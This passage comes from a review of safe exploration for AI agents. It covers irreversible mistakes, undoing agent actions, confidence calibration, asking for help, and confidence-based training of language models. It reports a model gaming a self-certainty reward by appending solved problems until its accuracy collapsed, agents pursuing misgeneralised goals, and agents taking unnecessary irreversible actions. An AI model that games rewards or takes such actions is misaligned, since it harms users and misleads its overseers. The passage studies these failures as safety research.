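In this example, half of all inputs are only 2 units away, but rare, enormous losses make the average infinite. No real accident causes an infinite loss. For real agents, the result matters when the worst plausible loss is more than the agent could ever make up.

The researchers also prove that caution can't guarantee low regret when every input is far from the familiar ones. Suppose that distance is always T, the number of rounds. Committing might always earn 1, or it might always earn 1 − LT, and the agent can't tell which without committing. With T = 100 and L = 2, committing once would lose 199 points in the bad case, while never committing would give up 100 points in the good case. If the two cases are equally likely, the average regret is 99.5 if the agent commits at once and 50 if it never commits. Abstaining prevents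 the large loss, but regret grows in proportion to T either way.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm avoids both problems when enough inputs are fairly familiar. It works as follows:

1. Draw a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin, and always abstain outside it.
2. Divide the region into small n-dimensional cubes with sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)).
3. When an input falls in a cube, commit unless

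average reward in the cube + confidence margin + L√n × w < 0

The confidence margin shrinks as the agent commits more often in that cube, and the last term allows for differences in reward within the cube. The agent is therefore optimistic inside the trusted region, and keeps committing in a cube until even a favourable estimate of the reward is negative. This optimism is acceptable because the region limits how bad a mistake can be. For a million rounds, the radius is 13.8, so with L = 1 a single mistake can lose only about 14 points.

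The expected regret is at most a constant times

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T)

where σ² measures the noise in the rewards. The first part is the cost of learning inside the trusted region, and the second is the reward the agent gives up by abstaining outside it. If the inputs always come from the same distribution, the chance of landing outside the region tends to zero as T grows, and so does the average regret per round.

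The bound on the average loss per round rises steeply with the number of features n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, after a million rounds it is 0.01 points with one feature and 0.32 with ten. Reducing it to 0.1 with ten features would take a trillion rounds. With one feature and a million rounds, the logarithms multiply the bound by about 190. If the constants are near 1, that makes it weaker than the guarantee for an agent that always abstains, which can't lose more than 1 point per round.

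The results of Liaw and Plaut's simulations look better than the bound. The simulations used one feature and up to 500,000 rounds, and compared the cautious algorithm with a standard optimistic one. The optimistic algorithm did well when committing was safe everywhere, and when committing was harmful far from the origin but such inputs were very rare. It failed badly when these harmful cases were fairly common, with about 5% of inputs outside the trusted region in the longest runs. The cautious algorithm did well in every case, although it gave up the reward from distant inputs even when committing there was safe.

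The model leaves out some of the most serious mistakes. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that its errors are irreparable only when the number of rounds is fixed, because the gains from a long enough run can outweigh any single loss. A loss in their model is therefore more like the fixed 20 points in the opening illustration, only much larger, whereas the loss from a trap grows with the time the agent would otherwise have gone on earning. The model also assumes that abstaining is always safe and that an agent's actions don't affect later inputs, but neither assumption holds for a rover halfway up a slope of loose sand.

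### Finding out whether damage can be repaired

The theorems can't establish which kind of mistake a particular agent might make. Resets, a simulator, a limit on losses, or evidence that damage can be repaired could settle this in a given application.

The case for exploring is strong when a robot can reliably reset after a mistake. Some robots now learn to reset themselves while they learn their task, and others have a recovery routine for each task. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that improve through their own experience, recommends that researchers also record human resets and interventions. Otherwise a robot might seem to recover on its own when a person has been resetting it.

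A robot that cannot be reset has to make sure it can return from wherever it goes. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* compared several simulated rovers on Martian terrain. One rover checked that each place was safe but not that it could return from there, and it soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target.

Exploring in a simulator helps only if the simulator correctly models which mistakes are permanent. If its simulated rovers can always drive out of loose sand, they will learn to treat it as harmless.

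Mistakes don't have to be reversible if the losses are limited and the agent can absorb them. In the model of Riou and colleagues, an agent loses at most 1 point per round, so if its starting budget is larger than the number of rounds, it can't go broke and can explore as freely as in an ordinary bandit problem. A company could get some of the same protection by capping what a purchasing agent may spend, although this wouldn't limit other kinds of harm.

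Software might seem the easiest place to repair damage, because one can copy a file before changing it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring things exactly:

- someone has recorded the earlier state in full,
- the agent, or whoever it acts for, can restore that state without anyone else's help, and
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

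A backup can't meet the last condition once an agent has sent a private document to the wrong person.

Later changes can also make undoing an action harmful. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit but also erased work someone else had added afterwards. Deleting a table the agent had created made a database look exactly as it had before, but could destroy a row added in the meantime. Merging the versions preserved both edits when they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved.

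Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 tools for AI agents into five classes by how reversible their effects are. They put 62% in the safest class, which includes tools that only read data. Of the remaining 203 tools, 57% went into the least reversible class. These labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI system's help and changed 73, moving 67 tools to a less reversible class. The labels changed partly because the rules were unclear, for example about whether an automatic notification counts as something an outsider has seen. The changes also show that people who know these tools well can find it hard to tell whether a mistake is reversible.

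*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that developers can always return a language-model agent to an earlier point in its records, but can reverse only some of its effects on the outside world. Restoring the agent without reversing those effects can cause new damage. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), an agent restored to an earlier checkpoint may send a payment a second time unless the system keeps a record of past payments. Of the 435 works in that survey, only 27 provide any way to roll back.

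Evidence from one kind of task may not carry over to another. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 2,518 runs by AI agents. After their first mistake, agents recovered 76% of the time in software engineering, but less than a fifth of the time when operating a computer. Noticing the mistake made almost no difference to recovery in either. The study also found that 75% of the agents' unsafe actions were irreversible and that almost none were necessary for the task. Such an unnecessary action isn't worth even a tiny chance of harm, because the agent has nothing to gain from it.

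## Whether stated confidence can be trusted

An agent can avoid an irreversible mistake only if it has some warning that its predictions may be wrong. Exploration bonuses, uncertainty penalties and requests for help usually rely on the model's own confidence for this warning, so none of them works as intended when that confidence is too high.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose that each morning the rover's model predicts the chance of a trouble-free drive. After 300 drives, an engineer groups them by prediction and counts how many in each group went well.

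| Predicted chance of a trouble-free drive | Drives | Trouble-free drives with a calibrated model | Trouble-free drives with an overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 52 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 65 |
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 78 |

In the last row, the overconfident model predicted trouble on 5 drives, and the rover had trouble on 22. The same check works for ranges. A two-standard-deviation band should contain the true value about 95% of the time. If the model reports half the correct standard deviation, the band contains the true value only 68% of the time, and if it reports a quarter, only 38%.

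A model can be calibrated without being useful. If 90% of all drives go well, a model that predicts a 90% chance of success every morning is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the rover choose a route.

Overconfidence weakens both curiosity and caution. For example, if the five networks agree about route B more closely than they should, the model might report a standard deviation of 0.4 instead of 2.

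| | Route A | Route B, standard deviation 2 | Route B, standard deviation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic score | 6 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Pessimistic score | 4 | 0 | 3.2 |

The optimistic rover now stays on route A, so it never collects the data that would correct the model. Route B is also above the safety threshold of 1, so a rover that asks for help only when a route might fall below the threshold wouldn't ask. If the model also overestimated route B's reward at 6, the pessimistic score would be 5.2, and even a pessimistic rover would take route B. With the correct standard deviation, that score would be 2, and the rover would stay on route A.

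### What the safety proofs assume

The guarantees for SafeOpt and SOOPER require the model's confidence bands to contain the truth everywhere and in every round, with high probability. Bands that are each right 95% of the time aren't enough. If their errors were independent, a hundred of them would all be right only about 0.6% of the time. The theorems therefore use wider bands, but the guarantees still depend on those bands containing the truth.

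An engineer can check calibration on data kept out of training, and widen the bands until they contain the right share of outcomes. But a model can pass this test and still be overconfident on unfamiliar ground. Suppose it predicts a 95% chance of success for each of 1,000 drives. If 950 of the 980 drives on familiar ground succeed and all 20 on unfamiliar ground fail, the overall success rate is exactly 95%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated.

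Planning makes this worse. In the earlier example of a hundred routes all worth 4, about 95 of the bands will contain the true value if the model reports its uncertainty correctly. But about nine times in ten, the planner will pick a route whose whole band lies above 4. An engineer therefore needs to check the predictions for the actions the agent chooses, as well as for a random sample.

Test data also can't show what happens when conditions change. On Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, the ensemble's members disagreed less even as its errors grew. A correction fitted on the dry floor would have widened the bands everywhere, but it wouldn't have widened them further when the floor changed.

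The theorems about asking a mentor require a reliable measure of how similar two situations are, but not calibrated probabilities. In Plaut's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumped for any spot over 3 mm, an agent that compared spots only by size would treat a dangerous case as familiar. Plaut leaves open whether existing novelty detectors measure similarity in the way the theorems require.

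### Failing to notice that the goal has moved

In the video game CoinRun, a character jumps over walls and gaps to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learns to collect it about 95% of the time. When researchers move the coin, the agent jumps past it and runs to the right-hand wall. In another game, Maze, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, then put the cheese elsewhere. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

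Both agents still move skilfully, but towards the wrong goal. Their training gave them no way to tell whether the goal was the object or the place, so asking would be sensible. However, an agent can be confident about which button to press even when it is unsure which goal its designers meant.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested whether a CoinRun agent could use low confidence in its next action to decide when to ask for help. The researchers recorded the probability the agent gave its most likely action during training. In the altered game, the agent asked for help when that probability fell below a threshold, such as the 20th percentile of the recorded values. It always performed better with this help than without it, even when it asked very rarely. But it tended to ask only after it had gone wrong, which would be too late if the mistake were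 irreversible.

Plaut also reports a larger follow-up study by Czempin and colleagues (2026). In that study, once the agent asked for help, a mentor controlled the agent for the rest of the level. The researchers compared several ways of deciding when to ask with a baseline that called the mentor at the start of randomly chosen levels.

Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asked when its confidence in its preferred action was low. Under the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of confidence. If that probability is 1%, the agent has a 39% chance of having asked after 50 steps and an 87% chance after 200, so it seldom asks on levels it finishes quickly and usually asks if it has gone a long time without success.

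More elaborate methods, including an ensemble and a detector trained to recognise unfamiliar inputs, did no better than the random baseline. Plaut suggests that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than such detectors are normally used to find. The best methods had only moderate success.

The fixed-probability rule works in CoinRun because running to the wall does no harm. If the wrong goal were the edge of a cliff, the agent might fall before it asked for help. Plaut proposes a version of the game in which reaching the wrong goal kills the agent. This would be a much better test of whether the agent can recognise the problem in time.

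### Language models' answer probabilities

Multiple-choice questions make calibration easier to measure. A language model assigns a probability to each answer letter, and its answer is the most probable one. Researchers can then check whether answers assigned 80% probability are right 80% of the time.

Earlier studies disagreed about this, so Plaut and two colleagues tested 15 language models on five sets of questions. The answer depended on the kind of model. A base model has learned only to predict text, while a chat model has had further training, called post-training, to make it a helpful assistant. Base models were well calibrated, and more so as they became more capable, but chat models were poorly calibrated, and the study found no such improvement among the more capable ones.

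The chat models were still correct more often when their probabilities were higher, and this relationship was stronger in more capable models. Post-training therefore seems to distort information about uncertainty without erasing it.

Plaut illustrates the difference with an imaginary model that gives every correct answer a probability of 0.9 and every wrong answer 0.8. Its probabilities are badly calibrated but perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. An agent that asked for help whenever the probability was below 0.85 would catch every error, but one that used the probabilities to calculate its expected loss would do badly, because it would treat each wrong answer as 80% likely to be right.

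A rule for when to ask only needs confidence scores to rank cases correctly, whereas a safety band or an uncertainty penalty also needs the scores themselves to be accurate. Engineers can correct distorted scores if they have enough questions with known answers. That correction may not hold for different questions, and question-and-answer tests give little indication of how an agent will behave over a task with many steps.

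### Rewarding a language model for certainty

Developers often improve a language model's reasoning by having it attempt many problems and rewarding the correct answers. This requires an answer key. If the model is usually more confident when it is right, its confidence might replace the answer key. *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with a method called Intuitor.

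Intuitor's only reward is self-certainty. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the vocabulary has V tokens and token v has probability p(v), the self-certainty at that step is

−(1/V) Σ log(V × p(v))

This measure is zero if every token is equally likely and grows as the probabilities become more uneven. Entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, falls as they become more uneven. The score for a whole answer is the average over its tokens.

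| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 |

Neither measure depends on which token is correct, so a model that gives a probability of 0.97 to the wrong token scores as well as one that gives it to the right token.

For each problem, Intuitor generates several solutions and compares their scores. The advantage of each solution is

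(its self-certainty − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If three solutions score 18, 20 and 22, their advantages are −1, 0 and 1, so the model learns to write more like the solution that scored 22, even if it is wrong. A penalty discourages the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

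Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small base model, on 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared Intuitor with a version of the same training method that rewards correct answers.

| Test | Before training | Rewarded for correct answers | Rewarded for self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
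| LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval-O (reasoning about programs) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

Intuitor did almost as well on mathematics as training with correct answers, and better on programming, which neither method had trained on. On models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, it matched or beat training with correct answers on both mathematics tests, after the researchers changed the settings to stop an early collapse. The small model did best with one pass through the problems using Intuitor, followed by one using correct answers. It scored 67.2% on MATH500 this way, compared with 64.4% after two passes with correct answers.

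The reward was also easy to exploit. In one experiment, a fixed copy of the original model scored self-certainty. After about 100 updates, the model being trained learned to raise its score by adding an already solved problem to the end of its answer. Its answers grew much longer and its accuracy collapsed. Scoring each answer with the current version of the model prevented this, but the method still depended on what the model had already learned. A base version of Llama that started with almost no correct answers didn't improve.

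Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewarded models for confidence, measured as low entropy averaged over the tokens of each answer. They tested six chat models on five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500 and from 11.0% to 27.0% on AIME, a harder competition. Some of this gain might have come from learning the answer format the graders expected, so they also trained a version rewarded only for format, which reached 77.4% on MATH500 and 15.6% on AIME.

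Most of these gains were measured on the same questions used for training, although the model never saw the answers. This is reasonable if the aim is to adapt to a known set of questions, but it provides little evidence that the method works on new ones. On GSM8K, the only benchmark with separate training and test questions, the method beat the format reward on three of the six models and did slightly worse on the other three.

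### When confidence rises and accuracy falls

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed training for longer in *No Free Lunch*. They compared self-certainty with two entropy-based rewards and found that all three push the model towards certainty. Their self-certainty results on MATH500 show how much the outcome depends on the starting model.

| Training steps | Qwen2.5-3B (base) | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (chat) | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math (specialist) |
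|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| 20 | 58.3% | 62.1% | 63.0% |
| 40 | 52.6% | 59.1% | 64.6% |
| 60 | 49.6% | 53.4% | 65.6% |
| 80 | 45.4% | 49.6% | 67.0% |

The base model improved briefly and ended worse than it began, the chat model declined from the start, and the mathematics specialist kept improving. Zhang and colleagues think the specialist could deliberate less without getting worse because it already knew the subject well. Zhao and colleagues had found that Intuitor kept the same 3B base model near its best accuracy over two passes through the data, so the base model's decline must also depend on details of the training.

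Even the early improvement came mostly from better formatting. Before training, the 3B base model gave 291 correct answers on MATH500, but 31 of them were in the wrong format. After 20 steps it gave 289, with only one in the wrong format, so its score rose even though it solved no more problems. By step 40 it gave only 261 correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to hasty reasoning. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a recheck of the reasoning, became less common during training. In one problem, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, then kept doubting its answer until it ran out of space. After 40 steps of training to reduce entropy, a moderate increase in confidence helped it finish promptly with the correct answer. After 80 steps, a further increase led it to accept a mistake. It added the terms wrongly, wrote −5x +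 3 and stopped.

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang et al., 2026) reports the most extreme result. During training with Intuitor, Qwen3-1.7B's average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 between steps 30 and 80, while its accuracy on test problems fell from 73.43% to zero. Other comparisons in the paper show smaller declines in accuracy, including one from 69.7% to 62.7%, so a total collapse isn't inevitable.

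A model can be more certain of a wrong answer than it was of the right one. In one example, a model had to list the proper divisors of 284, the whole numbers below 284 that divide it exactly. Late in training, it worked out that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 off its list. It checked the incomplete list repeatedly without correcting the error. Its self-certainty was 101.60, compared with 93.74 when it had answered the same problem correctly earlier in training.

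Lu and colleagues also prove that a confidence reward can first help and then do harm. In a simplified version of their example, a model can give a common wrong answer with low certainty, the correct answer with medium certainty, or a rare wrong answer with high certainty. Let their certainties be 0, 1 and 2. Training for a time θ multiplies the weight of each answer by

e^(θ × certainty)

and the probabilities are these weights divided by their total.

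| θ | Common wrong answer | Correct answer | Rare wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 2.19 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 11% | 88% |

Training first moves probability from the common error to the correct answer, so accuracy rises. Under the same reward, it then moves probability from the correct answer to the error with the highest certainty. An early rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that more training will help.

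The researchers' own method, selective internal feedback (SIF), uses certainty more cautiously. It sorts the tokens of each answer from most to least certain and averages the certainty within each of ten windows spread across this ranking. One answer beats another if it is more certain in at least eight windows, so a few extremely certain tokens can't outweigh doubt elsewhere. An answer earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the other eligible answers. SIF also ignores answers shorter than 550 tokens and skips a problem if all its eligible answers earn the same reward.

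Qwen3-1.7B averaged 45.3% on 12 mathematics and science tests at the end of SIF training, compared with 43.5% for Intuitor at its best point and 39.2% before training. SIF also lost little accuracy late in training. But it rewards certainty without checking correctness, so an answer that is confidently wrong throughout would win every comparison. The experiments covered only small models and at most 115 training steps, and the researchers don't prove that SIF remains stable.

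### Answers and predictions about the world

When a rover's model of the world is confidently wrong about route B, driving the route can reveal the error. A language model trained with Intuitor gets no such correction when it is confident in a wrong answer, and it can raise its reward just by making its probabilities more extreme.

The collapse of these language models therefore doesn't show that every agent rewarded for its state of knowledge will become overconfident. For example, an agent rewarded for learning progress gets no reward for being confident in a wrong prediction, because the reward depends on real observations. But the rover loses this advantage on routes it never drives and on any route that destroys it.

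The danger of optimising a confidence score also applies to planning with a learned model. Zhao and colleagues' fixed scorer is like a fixed ensemble used to penalise a planner for uncertainty. The planner can't change the ensemble, but it can search for actions whose uncertainty the ensemble underestimates, much as the language model found text that raised its score. Letting the agent retrain its own uncertainty estimate could help if the changes come from new observations, but could make things worse if the agent is rewarded simply for being confident.

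Training for confidence might also make a language-model agent ask for help less often when it is wrong. This would happen if training raised the probability of wrong answers along with right ones and the agent asked only when its confidence fell below a fixed threshold. The risk is plausible but untested, because the experiments with Intuitor, entropy and SIF tested answers to set problems and gave the models nobody to ask.

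### Testing confidence in agents

Measuring the calibration of working agents under conditions that differ from training would settle much of this. Researchers would change the floor, the goal or the available tools, record the agent's stated chance of success or harm before each action, and compare these predictions with what happened. They would report results for actions the agent chose separately from results for randomly chosen actions.

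*INSIGHT* (2025) uses part of this design for robots. The researchers adapted a model that turns images and instructions into movements, and had a robot arm carry out tasks such as wiping and stirring in a toy kitchen. They collected uncertainty signals under familiar and altered conditions, and under unfamiliar conditions in a simulator. They also labelled the steps where the robot performed badly and should have asked for help. Labelling individual steps matters because a warning during the right task can still come too late to prevent damage.

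*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether software agents ask when a task lacks necessary information. Rewarding agents for well-chosen questions made them ask fewer unnecessary questions and miss fewer necessary ones on tasks they hadn't trained on. Training on database queries also improved their judgment about when to ask in software engineering, and vice versa. This suggests that knowing when to ask is partly a general skill. However, noticing a missing detail in a request is easier than noticing that the world no longer behaves as the model predicts.

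Predictions about rare disasters will be the hardest to test. To show with 95% confidence that an action causes harm less than once in 1,000 attempts, researchers would need about 3,000 attempts without harm. A simulator could supply those attempts only if it accurately reproduced the rare conditions in which the rover fails.

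## Whether danger can be recognised before it does harm

An agent could explore where its mistakes can be undone and hold back elsewhere, but only if it can tell the two apart. It can't always learn this by trial and error, because it may not survive its first encounter with some dangers. It needs evidence it can get without doing the dangerous thing, such as a resemblance to something familiar, practice in a harmless setting, prior beliefs about hazards, or a warning mild enough to survive. Researchers have built learning machines that use each of these, and experiments on people and mice show how animals use much the same evidence.

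### Resemblance to something familiar

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) uses the example of Philippe Petit, who walked a tightrope between two skyscrapers in 1974. Someone in Petit's position can't learn to make the crossing by falling off, so they would practise on a similar wire a few feet off the ground, where the same step has the same effect.

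The agent ASE starts with a set of safe actions and a measure of how much the results of any two actions can differ. If the difference is zero, whatever the agent learns about one action also holds for the other. The agent plans an optimistic route to its goal and follows it if it can show that the whole route is safe. Otherwise, it practises safe actions that resemble the doubtful ones. It adds an action to its safe set only if it also knows a safe way back.

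SafeOpt relies on similarity too, but ASE can also handle actions with random results. To certify such an action, the agent has to know every state the action might lead to, so Roderick and colleagues assume that every possible result has at least some known minimum probability. If that minimum is 5%, an agent that has tried an action 100 times has at most a 0.6% chance of having missed any particular result. The agent would need about 51,000 tries to get the same guarantee with a minimum of 1 in 10,000.

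With a few further assumptions, Roderick and colleagues prove that ASE will very probably never take a dangerous action, however long it runs, and will act almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps. They tested it on a grid of islands surrounded by dangerous cells and on a platform game where a bad jump could carry it over an edge. ASE never reached a dangerous state in either. Three methods without safety rules averaged between 85 and 5,016 dangerous states in the grid, and between 83 and 768 in the game.

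The weak point is the measure of similarity, which the designers have to supply. Practice on a low wire doesn't prepare a tightrope walker for the wind at a thousand feet. Designers can allow for small differences between the two wires, but only if they realise that wind matters.

### Practice where accidents are harmless

A machine can also learn to recognise danger in practice, before it faces any real danger. In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) let an agent roam a small practice grid for 4,000 attempts, often moving at random and colliding with a moving obstacle. They labelled the states that led to a collision within two steps, then trained a classifier to recognise them from the agent's direction, the obstacle's direction and the distance between the two. The classifier was right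 92% of the time.

The agent then had to learn to reach a goal in three larger grids with the same kind of obstacle. Whenever the classifier classed a situation as dangerous, the agent stopped exploring, moved out of the obstacle's path and waited. The researchers tried this with two standard learning methods, Q-learning and SARSA.

| Learning method and grid | Attempts ending in a collision, without the classifier | With the classifier |
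|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, grid 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% |
| Q-learning, grid 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| Q-learning, grid 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% |
| SARSA, grid 1 | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| SARSA, grid 2 | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| SARSA, grid 3 | 9.2% | 2.7% |

The agent with the classifier also reached its goal more often in all six comparisons. Some of the improvement may come from waiting rather than from recognising danger, because agents without the classifier could not stand still.

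Even the lowest rate in the table amounts to about 18 collisions in 2,000 attempts, which is still too many if the first one destroys the robot. The classifier also works only from the position of a moving obstacle, so it would give no warning of other hazards, such as a hole in the floor. Entezami and colleagues advise against relying on it alone in sensitive fields such as medicine, and point out that a suitable practice environment may be impossible to build.

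### Prior beliefs about hazards

An agent that can't practise has to start from whatever its designers believe. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) tested how much those beliefs matter. The agent has to cross a narrow bridge on a slippery grid, where it moves as intended 96% of the time and slips in each of four other ways 1% of the time. It can see which cells within two steps are dangerous, but it has to learn how its movements work.

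The agent represents its beliefs as counts of the results of its moves. It starts with imaginary counts and adds real results as it moves, and it estimates the probability of a result as that result's share of the total. An uninformed agent starts with a count of 1 for every result, so it estimates a 20% chance for each possible slip. A weakly informed agent starts with 12 for the intended move and 1 for each slip, which lowers the estimate for each slip to 6.25%. A well-informed agent starts with 96 for the intended move and 1 for each slip, which gives the correct 1%.

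One part of the agent learns to earn reward. Another estimates the risk of entering a dangerous cell within two steps and rules out any action for which

estimated risk + √(variance × C / (1 − C)) > risk limit

Here C is the confidence the agent requires. If C is 0.9, the safety margin is three standard deviations. The required confidence falls as the agent revisits a state. If every action exceeds the limit, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

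| Starting belief | Risk limit | Attempts | Crossings | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| Uninformed | 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Weakly informed | 33% | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 |
| Weakly informed | 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Well informed | 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Well informed | 0.33% | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| Q-learning without the risk limit | None | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

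Averaged over ten runs, the uninformed agent did worse on every measure under the stricter limit. It had an accident in 28% of attempts, compared with 11% under the lenient limit, and crossed the bridge fewer than 30 times in the first 500 attempts.

Mitta and colleagues traced the problem to what happened when this agent first saw a dangerous cell. It judged every action too risky and picked one at random. In one run it stood still, and nothing went wrong. The estimated chance of a given slip was then one in six for standing still and one in five for every other action, so it stood still again, which lowered the estimate for standing still further. It stayed in that cell until it slipped out by chance.

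This caution was self-confirming because the agent never learned whether the actions it avoided were safe. A pessimistic rover on route A has the same problem, but it at least earns a steady reward. The agent on the bridge had no safe place to stay, so its caution prevented neither failure nor accidents.

Accurate beliefs didn't make an agent the safest at a given limit. The well-informed agent knew that a move beside a dangerous cell had only a 1% chance of going wrong, which the limit allowed, so it walked there and occasionally slipped. The weakly informed agent overestimated that chance and kept one cell further away. But overestimating the danger doesn't always help. With diagonal moves added, the weakly informed agent with the 1% limit made only 17.6 crossings in 500 attempts and had 14.5 accidents. Tightening the well-informed agent's limit cut its accidents to about one without reducing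 its crossings.

### Learning from warnings

An agent with poor starting beliefs might still learn from warnings. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) gave language models a single bit of feedback for each action, marking it as dangerous or not. A model planned a series of actions, received the warnings for those actions, and wrote rules for its next attempts. It kept only these rules from one round to the next.

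In one grid, a box blocks the direct route to the goal, and nobody can retrieve the box if the agent pushes it into a corner. The direct route earns 45 visible points and a detour earns 43, but a hidden score that counts the damage lowers the direct route to 35 and leaves the detour at 43. After a few warnings, a model wrote that "entering from the north is dangerous" and took the detour.

By the third round of three attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically triggered no warnings in any of the five grids. By the second round, it and Gemini 3 Flash had also learned to avoid warnings in five text-based tasks, such as migrating a database.

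Reflection without warnings could make the model's plan worse. In a boat-racing grid, Claude Sonnet's usual plan was already safe. When it reflected on the visible reward alone, it typically switched to going round the wrong way and ended with 45 dangerous steps in the final round. The switch also failed to game the score, as visible reward fell from 10 to −5. Reflecting on reward was enough to avoid the danger in a grid where the dangerous action also ruined the visible score.

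When half of all harmless steps drew a false warning, the hidden score fell by only 15% on average, because the model could look for warnings that recurred in the same situation. Two grids were unaffected, but the score in another fell by 59%. The experiments didn't include missed warnings, which would be more serious than false ones if an action were irreversible.

The timing of the warnings also limits what these results show. A model learned that the corner was a problem by pushing the box into it, after which the grid reset. Such a warning can only prevent the model from repeating the mistake. Preventing irreversible damage requires a warning while the agent can still turn back, as when a rover's wheels begin to slip at the gentle top of a slope. Gallego argues that reviewers or automatic monitors could supply warnings because recognising a bad step is easier than writing the rule that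 forbids it. That seems right for a box in a corner, but it depends on the reviewer knowing what a bad step looks like.

### People whose round can end early

In *Generalization and Search in Risky Environments*, Schulz, Wu and colleagues (2018) studied how people search when one bad result ends the game. In their first experiment, 61 participants chose among 21 positions on a line, where neighbouring positions gave similar rewards. Each round allowed up to ten choices, but a reward below a red line ended it early. Participants saw the reward at one safe position before they began.

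The researchers used the SafeOpt algorithm to sort the positions and checked which kinds people preferred. The odds that a participant would choose a position were about 2.3 times higher if SafeOpt classed it as safe, and higher by about the same factor again if it might be the best position. The odds were about a third lower if it was an expander, a position whose result might show that other positions were safe too. People stayed close to what they knew and put little effort into finding out what else was safe.

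The rule that best predicted their choices was to maximise the probability of staying above the threshold. For a rover with a threshold of 1, that probability is practically 100% on route A and 93% on route B, so the rover would take route A. How far above the threshold a reward might be makes no difference under this rule. A route certain to earn 2 would rank at least as high as route A.

The proportion of dangerous positions, those below the threshold, varied between groups from 55% to 80%, but it had no detectable effect on people's scores or on how far they moved between choices. Schulz and colleagues suggest that people may become equally cautious whenever there is a threshold, regardless of how many positions fall below it.

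A second experiment supports this. Its 62 participants searched a grid of 121 squares, and they favoured safe squares more strongly in rounds with a threshold, where a bad result could end the round, than in rounds without one. Estimates of how far they generalised from one square to another did not detectably differ between the two kinds of round. They seem to have learned about the grid in the same way in both, but used that knowledge more cautiously when there was a threshold.

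Participants also scored higher in the risky rounds. When nothing could end the round, they explored more widely, which lowered their early scores. Rounds were short, so they probably had too little time to benefit from what they found. Caution might work less well in a longer game where the best squares lay beyond squares they were unsure about.

People can also learn how far to trust similarity. In *Environment-sensitive generalization and exploration strategies*, Goetmaeckers, Wu and colleagues had 274 people search for truffles in two forests. Rewards changed gradually from place to place in one forest and abruptly in the other, and people generalised over longer distances in the gradual one. In a later test, the researchers showed one group only two rewards, too few to reveal whether rewards changed gradually or abruptly. The forest in the background still influenced how far people generalised.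 ASE can't do this, since its designers fix the measure of similarity in advance. The truffle task involved no danger, however, and people can generalise too far from a real threat. *Aversive generalization in human amygdala neurons* (2025) links neurons in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, to this kind of overgeneralisation and to choices in a later, safe environment.

### Caution without danger, and exploration under threat

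People sometimes avoid uncertainty even when there is nothing to fear. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, Abir and colleagues gave 194 people four tables, each with two decks of cards, and asked them to learn which deck on each table had more cards of a given colour. At each step, participants chose between two of the tables and turned over one card. Cards earned nothing until a test at the end, so the only reason to choose a table was to learn about it.

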